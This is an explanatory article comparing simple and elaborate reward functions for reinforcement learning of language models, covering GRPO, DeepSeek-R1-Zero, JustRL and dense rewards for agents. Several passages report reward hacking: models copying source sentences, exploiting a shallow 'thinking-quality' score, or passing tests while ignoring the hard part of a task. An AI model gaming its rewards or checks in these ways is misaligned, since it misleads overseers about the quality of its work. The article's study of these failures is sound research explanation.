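# Simple and elaborate reward functions in reinforcement learning of language models

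## What a reward function is and how it trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, a scoring rule called the reward function turns that output into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning late in training, mainly for mathematics and programming, and their reward functions vary widely. Some give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Others add up separate scores for layout, length, individual reasoning steps and how well the output meets written quality criteria. Researchers disagree about when the added detail makes a model better or worse, and whether that depends on the model's size.

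A reward function trains a language model through a fairly simple process, which one word problem can illustrate. A baker bakes 7 trays of 12 rolls and sells 59. How many rolls are left? The answer is 84 − 59 = 25.

### Policy, rollout, reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the problem and the text produced so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the cycle until it draws an end marker. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this process in reinforcement learning terms. The model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token, is the policy. Each token is an action, and a complete response is an episode, more commonly called a rollout. The reward is typically zero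 at every token except the last, which receives a single score for the whole response.

Because of the random draw, the same policy can produce different rollouts for the same problem. One might be "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25". Another might be "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 15". A third might contain two errors that cancel out, as in "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 25". A checker that compares only the final number with 25 gives these rollouts rewards of 1, 0 and 1. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the result, and a verifiable reward because the check needs a known answer and no judge of quality.

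### Base models, fine-tuning and zero RL

Every such policy begins as a base model. In pretraining, developers adjust a network until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, which is different from following instructions. Given the baker problem, a base model may well continue with a second problem about a florist, because worksheets list one problem after another.

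The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. Reinforcement learning then starts from the fine-tuned model. Zero RL skips SFT and starts from the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way with a short prompt template describing the desired layout.

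Wang and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the same update. For each token in a response, the update moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes the token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token of the example response. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which falls between the two methods, the model generates the responses itself, and the coefficient is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the reward. A reward function with any number of terms affects training only through this coefficient. The coefficient can be negative, so training can also make the tokens of poor responses less likely.

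### From scores to an update

Several algorithms compute the coefficient. The one that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. For rollout *i* with reward r_i, the advantage is

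A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy attempts the baker problem eight times and only one attempt ends in 25. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65. Each wrong one has (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 where this calculation divides by 8, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

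With an outcome reward, GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, whether or not the step was correct. If the only successful rollout is the one with two errors that cancel, its false "7 × 12 = 74" receives the same +2.65 advantage as its other tokens. If a failed rollout multiplies correctly and gets only the subtraction wrong, training still makes its correct "84" less likely. These errors in assigning credit average out only over many groups, and only to the extent that correct steps appear more often in successful rollouts.

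Clipping and a KL penalty keep the policy from changing too abruptly. Clipping limits the benefit of moving a probability far from its old value in an update, and the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on a prompt is the product of a direction and the group's standard deviation. The direction points away from the wrong rollouts and towards the correct ones. With k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four in eight. A group with one success in eight therefore moves the policy less than an evenly split group, even though its correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65. The proof covers only the first update after sampling and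 excludes clipping and the KL penalty.

Division by the standard deviation is optional. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it, so the advantages in the example become +0.875 and −0.125. The update is then multiplied by the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.11 for one success in eight and 0.25 for four in eight. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO on problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Bay and Yearick simulated the difference with 6,000 one-parameter stand-ins for prompts. The hardest quarter reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation did not use a language model, so it illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how much the division matters in a real training run.

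### Groups with no signal

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the advantage formula gives 0/0. Some implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does. Others add a small constant to the denominator, as *BV-Blend* (2026) does, which also makes the advantages zero. The same happens when all eight rollouts succeed, or when all eight score 0.7 on a graded scale. *ExTra* (2026) proves that equal rewards produce no reward-driven gradient, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the policy.

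*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* shows the effect in practice. This 2026 paper gathered 190 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either failed in all 512 attempts or solved in all 512. On those problems the KL term dominated the update, so training mostly kept the policy from changing.

How often this happens depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the rollouts in a group of G all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups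 of eight, 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. About 11% would give none at any group size, because the model had solved them in all of its 64 recorded attempts or in none. These figures describe one fixed model, and the share changes during training because problems the policy has mastered also give no signal.

One remedy doesn't change the reward. DAPO, another relative of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples replacements. This required 3.5 times as much sampling in Bay and Yearick's simulation.

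Changing the reward is the other remedy. *SCOPE-RL* measures the fraction of prompts whose rollouts differ in reward, and that fraction depends on the reward function as well as on the prompts. If the reward function adds one point for putting the answer in tags, and two of the eight failed attempts used tags, those two have advantages of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. The group has a training signal again, but it favors tags and does not directly make 25 more likely. A bonus of 0.1 points would give the same advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation. Much of the argument over elaborate rewards is about whether restoring a signal in this way eventually leads the policy towards correct answers.

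### From human preferences to checkable answers

Early work on reinforcement learning for text took its rewards from formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an output overlaps with a reference translation or summary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to reward qualities that no formula captured well. They paid labelers to pick the best of four outputs for each prompt, and trained a reward model (a network that outputs a single score) to predict the picks. They then used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to produce outputs that scored higher.

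For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose output people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers had judged accuracy quickly by checking for copied text. The labels were also noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of the choices for sentiment and 46% for one of the summary tasks.

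OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the approach to large models in 2022. In 2023, Direct Preference Optimization removed the need for a separate reward model by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Learned scores remained standard even where answers could be checked. For example, the original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model for school and competition mathematics.

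Verifiable rewards replace the learned judge with a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define such a reward as a fixed amount for a correct response and zero otherwise. They say it takes little compute, is easy to audit and is hard to exploit. But it is sparse, so some groups of responses again give no training signal. It also works only for tasks with checkable answers, so preference models stayed in use for writing, conversation and safety, often in the same training pipeline as the answer checks.

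### What goes into a reward

The same few kinds of term recur across studies. On the baker problem they would work like this:

- An accuracy term gives a point if the final answer is 25.
- A format term gives a point for the required layout, for instance reasoning and answer in separate tags, whether or not the answer is right.
- A length term subtracts points when a response runs past a limit or misses a target length.
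- A repetition term subtracts points when a response loops through the same phrases.
- A process term scores the intermediate steps, so "7 × 12 = 84" earns credit even if the subtraction then goes wrong.
- A rubric term comes from a judge, usually another language model, that marks the response against written criteria such as "explains why the sold rolls are subtracted".

A reward with many of these terms is complex in the most familiar sense. There are at least three other senses, and a reward can be complex in one but simple in another. It may give credit at every step or even every token, rather than once at the end. It may need a trained model to compute it, rather than only a rule. It may also change during training. For example, Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit from one training round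 to the next.

The word "simple" can therefore describe different rewards. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward for R1-Zero as based "solely" on the correctness of the final answer, but the section on reward design adds a format reward of equal weight. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses only correctness in its mathematics stage, on the ground that format rewards can hinder exploration. Both papers can fairly call their rewards simple, even though only one includes a format reward, which other researchers treat as the component to test.

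| Reward | Terms | When credit arrives | What computes it | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries with ongoing labelling | Preference score, KL penalty | Once per response | Learned model, plus a formula for the penalty | Yes, with new labels |
| *DeepSeekMath*, outcome version with repeated retraining | One score | Once per response | Learned model | Yes, with new rollouts |
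| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | Accuracy, format | Once per response | Rules | No |
| *Reasoning Curriculum*, mathematics stage | Accuracy | Once per response | Answer check | No |

The *DeepSeekMath* reward has fewer terms than the one for R1-Zero, but it is far more complicated to compute because its single term is the output of a neural network that the developers retrain as the policy changes. The number of terms also depends on where the KL penalty is placed. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it inside the reward, whereas GRPO puts the same kind of penalty in the training objective, where it doesn't count as a reward term.

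Experiments often change several of these things at once. Replacing an answer check with a process reward model makes credit more frequent and swaps a rule for a learned judge. Moving from partial credit early in training to a bare answer check later changes both the density of the reward and its schedule. If the model improves, the comparison alone can't show which change was responsible. Pan and colleagues add that the choice of algorithm, the training data and the sampling method all interact with the reward, which makes reported gains hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

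## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Anyone who trains a model on the baker problem wants it to produce 25, and an outcome reward gives points only for that answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a policy's average reward equals the share of problems it solves. This no longer holds if the reward includes another term. Suppose the developers add 0.5 points for numbered steps. A policy that solves 60% of problems and numbers its steps half the time averages 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A policy that solves 50% and always numbers its steps averages 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Training favors the second policy, although it solves fewer problems.

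There are also few ways to exploit an answer check. A learned judge scores any text, including kinds absent from its training data, and thousands of updates push the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. Comparing the final answer with the correct one gives the same result however persuasive the response sounds. The policy can still earn undeserved reward through lucky guesses, errors that cancel out, and faults in the program that extracts the answer.

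Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the policy free to find its own method. For example, it could solve the baker problem by splitting 59 into 7 × 8 + 3. Selling 8 rolls from each tray leaves 7 × 4 = 28, and selling 3 more leaves 25. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, while a step reward that checks for "84" would give its reasoning no credit.

Rewarding only the final answer requires an answer that can be checked. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts mathematics and code with human reading preferences, which are subjective and therefore a poorer target for reward-based training.

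### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The current form of this view comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 and again in *Nature* that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher calling the work "quite influential". Many later projects, including JustRL, discussed below, take it as their starting point.

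DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The main test was the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative solutions, although the reward had no term for either behavior. DeepSeek had skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human-written solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would limit what the model tried.

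R1-Zero's reward included a format term, so the reward was not strictly answer-only early in training, when some rollouts used the tags and others didn't. Once every rollout in a group uses the tags, the term adds the same amount to each reward, and only accuracy affects the advantages.

Other factors contributed to the result. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The base model's pretraining data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this data enabled the model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened methods already in that data, rather than led the model to find its own.

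### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned rewards

DeepSeek used no neural reward model to score answers or steps in reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes computation and complicates the pipeline.

The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), by the DeepSeek-AI team, says more about process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score the steps of a solution. It raises three difficulties:

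- In general reasoning it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes further resources.

DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and useful for guiding a search, but judged their benefits too small to justify the added computation in large-scale training. In the supplement, it lists PRMs under unsuccessful attempts, but cautions that these failures don't mean the approach can't produce good reasoning models. The passage gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how close the attempts came to succeeding. The word "inevitably" is also stronger than DeepSeek's published evidence, since the hacking it documents from its own training involved a reward model for human preferences.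 Other groups have since tested PRMs with varying results.

DeepSeek's released model, DeepSeek-R1, had a more elaborate reward than R1-Zero. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward term equal to the share of words in the target language. Comparing training with and without this term showed that it slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. For general requests, DeepSeek also trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, since longer use could lead to reward hacking.

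R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%. It scored higher than R1-Zero on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (83.3% against 46.6%), but lower on problems from the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, so these differences don't show the effect of the reward alone.

DeepSeek's results show that a rule-based answer check, with a simple format term, can make a very large model much better at mathematics. But DeepSeek published no full comparison of reward designs, so we can't tell from these results whether a richer reward would have done worse. The supplement lists only one reward ablation, for the language term.

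The supplement also reports that DeepSeek first tried the approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, which left open whether an answer-only reward could work on a small model.

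### JustRL: a simple recipe for small models

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) showed that it could, at least for small models that had already learned to reason. They trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Both were distilled models, meaning they had been fine-tuned on the outputs of larger ones. The first already solved 30% of AIME 2024 and the second 59%, so neither started from the same position as DeepSeek's unsuccessful small models.

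The reward was binary. A light rule-based checker looked for the correct final answer, and no term scored format, length or steps. The rest of the recipe was just as plain:

- GRPO with eight rollouts per problem
- one training stage from start to finish
- fixed settings, the same for both models
- no KL penalty
- no filtering of problems by difficulty
- a cap of 16,000 tokens on prompt and response together

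The only refinement He and colleagues allowed was "clip higher". Ordinary clipping limits rises and falls in a token's probability equally, but their version allowed larger rises (up to 28% in an update) than falls (up to 20%), which helps the model keep sampling unlikely tokens.

| Starting model | Average before | Average after JustRL | Elaborate rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.65% | 54.87% | ProRL-V2, 53.08% |
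| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.74% | 64.32% | QuestA, 63.81% |

The averages cover nine mathematics benchmarks. The summary of the blog version of *JustRL* gives 54.5% for the first model, although its table has 54.87%. The lower figure is also reasonable, because the average moved between 54.27% and 54.62% over another 480 training steps. The half-point lead over QuestA is therefore about the size of the variation between checkpoints of a single run. The 1.8-point lead over ProRL-V2 is larger than that variation, but it still comes from comparing one trained model with another.

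He and colleagues put their computing cost at about half that of the rivals. The estimate assumes that ProRL-V2 and QuestA discarded half of their sampled problems as too easy or too hard. If they discarded none, the budgets come out roughly equal, which is still a respectable result for the simpler recipe. Against DeepScaleR, an earlier three-stage method that averaged 44.88% from the same starting model as ProRL-V2, JustRL used more computation. The formulas in the blog version give about 140 billion tokens for JustRL and 22 billion for DeepScaleR. (The printed total for DeepScaleR is 2.2 billion, ten times too small.)

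None of these comparisons isolates the reward. ProRL-V2 used a scheduled length penalty along with many training stages, resets of the KL reference model and selective sampling. QuestA's main addition was a curriculum that gave the model partial solutions as hints, so beating it is little evidence about reward terms. JustRL simplified nearly everything at once, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the settings, the data, the checker or some interaction among them made it work. The comparisons do show that a binary reward was enough to match the elaborate recipes on these two models.

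### What happened when JustRL's reward grew

The more direct evidence comes from two ablations on the DeepSeek-distilled model, each trained for more than 3,000 steps. Adding a penalty for responses that ran into the last 4,000 tokens of the allowance lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from about 55% to 50%. When He and colleagues kept the penalty and also switched to a more lenient verifier, which recognizes more correct answers written in unexpected ways, accuracy fell to about 45%.

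They attribute the penalty's harm to lost exploration. Their evidence is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 in the original run but fell to 0.5 or 0.6 in both modified runs. In the usual units, an entropy of 1.3 corresponds to a choice among nearly four equally likely tokens, and 0.55 to a choice among fewer than two. On their account, the penalty pushed the policy towards short responses before it had learned which approaches worked, so its rollouts became less varied and contained fewer new solutions to reinforce.

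This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that entropy and accuracy fell together. The response lengths complicate this explanation. Responses in the original run shortened to 4,000–5,000 tokens by step 1,000 without any penalty, and all three runs ended at similar lengths. Accuracy diverged only after about step 2,000. By then the average response was far below the range where the penalty applied, so the penalty could affect only unusually long attempts. Those may well have been at the hardest problems, where cutting exploration short would do the most harm. A run that kept the penalty but held entropy up by other means would test this explanation.

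The lenient verifier's effect is harder to explain, since it made fewer mistakes about which answers were correct. He and colleagues suggest that the strict verifier may have given more varied rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts on the baker problem reach 25, but two write it in a form that the strict verifier can't parse. The strict verifier gives six 1s and two 0s, which produces a training signal, while the lenient one gives eight 1s, which produces none. Another possibility they offer is that having to write answers precisely made the model's reasoning more precise.

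If either explanation is right, the result isn't clear evidence for rewarding only the answer. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their layout imposes a format requirement, even though the reward has a single term. The lenient verifier was more elaborate software, but its reward was closer to pure correctness. He and colleagues also never tested the lenient verifier without the length penalty, so its effect alone is unknown.

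The size of the drops should also be interpreted cautiously. Five points on AIME is one and a half problems out of 30, although averaging over 32 attempts per problem makes the score steadier than that suggests. For the DeepSeek-distilled model trained with the original recipe, He and colleagues report 52.6% in the results table, about 55% in the ablation and 58% in the caption to the training curve. A five-point gap between single runs is suggestive. The full ten-point drop is harder to attribute to noise, but it resulted from two changes made together.

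He and colleagues recommend starting with a simple baseline and adding complexity only when that baseline demonstrably fails. They note that the same length penalty helped in the DAPO project, where it originated, and they expect extra techniques to be useful in some settings, such as those with noisier rewards.

### A direct comparison on medical questions

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, compared an answer-only reward with several that also score the reasoning, using the same model and data. The data were multiple-choice medical questions built from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "drug X may treat disease Y", and each question required following a chain of these links. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B with GRPO and tested it on 3,675 separate questions.

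Every reward in the first experiment included a point for the correct option. The additions were:

- path alignment, which measures how many of the entities on the correct chain appear in the response
- similarity, which measures the overlap in words between the response and a reasoning trace written by Gemini 2.5 Pro
- all rewards combined

Kansal and Jha also used a thinking-quality score, which gave half its credit for reasoning longer than 20 characters and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "therefore". They found that it often led to reward hacking, which isn't surprising, because a model can earn full credit without reasoning any better.

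| Training | Answer only | Answer + path | Answer + similarity | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT, 5,000 examples | 69.36% | 67.51% | 68.03% | not reported |
| No SFT, 10,000 examples | 67.56% | 64.24% | 65.74% | 68.44% |
| No SFT, 24,660 examples | 70.18% | 68.41% | 65.77% | 68.44% |
| After SFT, 5,000 examples | 79.46% | 68.03% | not reported | 55.21% |

The untrained model scored 64.98%. Without supervised fine-tuning, the answer-only reward scored higher than the answer reward plus any one other reward at every data size. Compared with all rewards combined, it scored 1.7 points higher at 24,660 examples but 0.9 points lower at 10,000. With 3,675 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so neither gap is decisive. The combined reward scored exactly 68.44% at both data sizes, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

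After supervised fine-tuning on 19,660 examples, the combined reward scored 55.21%, far below the fine-tuned model's 70.86% before reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha still kept path alignment for their final model instead of rewarding only the answer, but they changed the answer term so that a correct option earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. This scored 82.20%, the best result among the 8-billion-parameter runs. They argue that the path term rewards the model for bringing in the facts it needs, and that the heavier penalty for wrong answers encourages it to look for alternatives. They think the path term becomes useful only after fine-tuning has taught the model the facts.

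The heavier penalty is an odd explanation, given how GRPO computes advantages. Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question. When their rewards differ, the formula gives +1 to the higher and −1 to the lower, whatever the size of the gap. Changing the answer term from 1 for right and 0 for wrong to 0.1 and −1 widens the gap from 1 to 1.1. This changes which rollout gets the higher reward only when a wrong response beats a right one on path alignment by between 1 and 1.1 points, out of a maximum of 1.5. The two versions of the answer term should therefore perform identically when used alone and almost identically when combined with path alignment. Alone, they scored 79.46% and 79.54%, but with path alignment they scored 68.03% and 82.20%. Either the runs differed in some other way or results in this setup vary a lot from run to run. In both cases, the small gaps in the table can't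 establish which reward is better.

With groups of two, the answer-only reward also gives no signal when both rollouts are right or both are wrong, which happens at least 54% of the time at the untrained model's accuracy of about 65%. Adding a path term gives the two responses different rewards in most of these pairs, but the higher-scoring one then gets the same advantage as a correct response gets over a wrong one, even when both are wrong and it only mentions more of the right entities.

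Kansal and Jha then trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the path reward and the heavier penalty. It reached 83.62%, compared with 75.95% for supervised fine-tuning alone, but they report no answer-only run at that size. Reinforcement learning with the plain answer check raised the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from 70.86% to 79.46%, about three quarters of the gain achieved with the best composite reward.

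## The case for partial credit and denser rewards

JustRL's two starting models could already solve many competition problems, so a binary reward had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. The case for richer rewards starts from models that rarely succeed. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this gives:

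| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that all eight rollouts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails, so at a success rate of p = 0.01 the policy learns from only about one group in 13. Larger groups help, but slowly, since a 50% chance of at least one success takes 69 rollouts at p = 0.01 and 693 at p = 0.001. Failed rollouts also use as much computation as successful ones.

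Partial credit can restore the differences in reward within a group. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes ten tests, and four attempts pass 0, 3, 5 and 8 of them. A binary reward gives all four attempts 0. A reward equal to the share of tests passed gives 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.37, −0.34, +0.34 and +1.37. Training then makes the program that passes eight tests more likely. If such programs tend to be close to fully correct ones, the policy will eventually produce some that pass all ten. But a program can also pass eight tests by ignoring the difficult part of the task, and then the same update moves the policy toward programs that don't lead to a full solution.

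### Credit over long tasks

The signal disappears faster when a task takes many steps. An agent is a model that acts over several turns by issuing commands and reading the results. If its task needs ten steps in a row and it gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the task in 0.6^10 ≈ 0.6% of attempts, and all eight attempts in a group fail 95% of the time. It gets the first step right in 60% of attempts, so a reward for that step would differ between rollouts in about 98% of groups. As the agent masters the first step, it reaches the second more often and can start to learn that one.

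Intermediate rewards can also show which actions deserve credit. With an outcome reward, GRPO discourages every turn of a failed attempt. If rewards arrive along the way, an algorithm can instead credit each action only with the rewards that follow it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) attaches each turn's reward to the last token of the action. PPO's second network, which estimates future reward, then passes credit back to earlier tokens. An algorithm that uses only the sum of the rewards loses this information about timing.

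### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, uses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. For a language model the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the potential might measure how promising that text looks. A move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

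F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Over an episode that runs from s_0 to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the designer sets the potential at the end of an episode to zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

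On the baker problem, with γ = 1, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.5 once the response contains a correct "84", and 0 at the end. Writing "84" then adds 0.5 to the reward, and finishing the response subtracts 0.5. A response that multiplies correctly but gets the subtraction wrong therefore totals 0, as it would under the outcome reward. The benefit comes from when the rewards arrive. If the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, the multiplication gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the subtraction gets −0.5, so the penalty goes to the step that went wrong.

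The same arithmetic shows that potential-based shaping can't create a learning signal in ordinary GRPO when every response in a group fails. GRPO compares only the total rewards, and those would still be equal. Partial credit can restore a signal only by making the totals differ, and it then loses the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

Most partial credit for language models lacks this protection, because the policy keeps its points for intermediate successes even when the final answer is wrong. For example, a reward for the share of tests passed gives a higher score to a policy that passes nine of ten tests on every problem than to one that solves 60% of problems completely and passes no tests on the rest. A policy that solved every problem would still score highest, but training seldom produces one, and the reward can favor the wrong policy along the way. Some partial credit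 even changes which policy scores highest. If an agent earns a point each time it picks up a key, the best policy may be to keep dropping the key and picking it up again. A potential-based reward would subtract the point each time the agent dropped the key.

### Can a model learn the same thing from final results?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that final results can carry nearly as much information as step rewards. They compare two datasets of recorded attempts, one with a reward for every step and the other with only each attempt's total. A learner can use the totals to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its total. Similarly, a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that list the items but print only the total.

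Their main theorem bounds the error that this procedure makes in estimating how well a policy would do:

error ≲ H^{3/2} √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the attempts become twice as long, keeping the same bound takes eight times as many of them. That is a large increase, but the number of attempts needed grows as a power of their length, whereas researchers had feared it would grow exponentially.

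C measures coverage. Each step in each situation has a ratio, which is how often the policy of interest takes that step divided by how often the policy that collected the data took it. C is the largest of these ratios. The data must contain each step that a good policy would take, and contain it reasonably often, but the steps need not all occur in the same attempt.

This assumption excludes the case that motivates partial credit. If the data come from a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that always solves it must take some successful final step at least 100 times as often, so C is at least 100. If the data contain no successes at all, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

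In text generation, when each token is a step and the state includes everything written so far, covering the last step means covering the whole response, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of training on preferences. Their analysis requires the same coverage for learning from step rewards, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but the guarantee is weak for both. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset. They don't analyze online training, in which the policy keeps generating new attempts as it does in GRPO, and leave it to future work.

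In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever reference policy the designer picks. They define a step's advantage as the change it makes to the expected final reward when the reference policy completes the task. With γ = 1, this is a case of potential-based shaping, with the reference policy's expected reward as the potential.

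Many methods instead reward each step with its Q-value, which is the expected final reward after taking that step. Summing Q-values counts the same expected reward again at every step. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes this sum scores below the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. The task is artificial, but it is relevant to process reward models because some of them learn to predict Q-values.

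### Dense rewards for agents

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested reward density in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. In a typical game, the agent takes a keycard from a case, unlocks a chest with it and removes an object. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 episodes and varied how often the game's built-in reward function gave a reward. They used two algorithms, PPO and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and has no value network. Before this training, the model won 29% of games.

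| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (on completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward did better than the sparse one with both algorithms, by 17 and 20 points. The middle density worked as well as the densest with RLOO but left PPO no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to density because its gradient estimates are unbiased, but that doesn't explain why PPO did worse with the middle density than with the sparse reward. The test set had 100 games, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The gaps between sparse and densest are probably real for these trained models, but PPO's 12-point dip could partly be noise. The results support the claim that dense rewards speed up learning, but they were measured after a fixed 150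 epochs, and the sparse runs might have caught up with more training.

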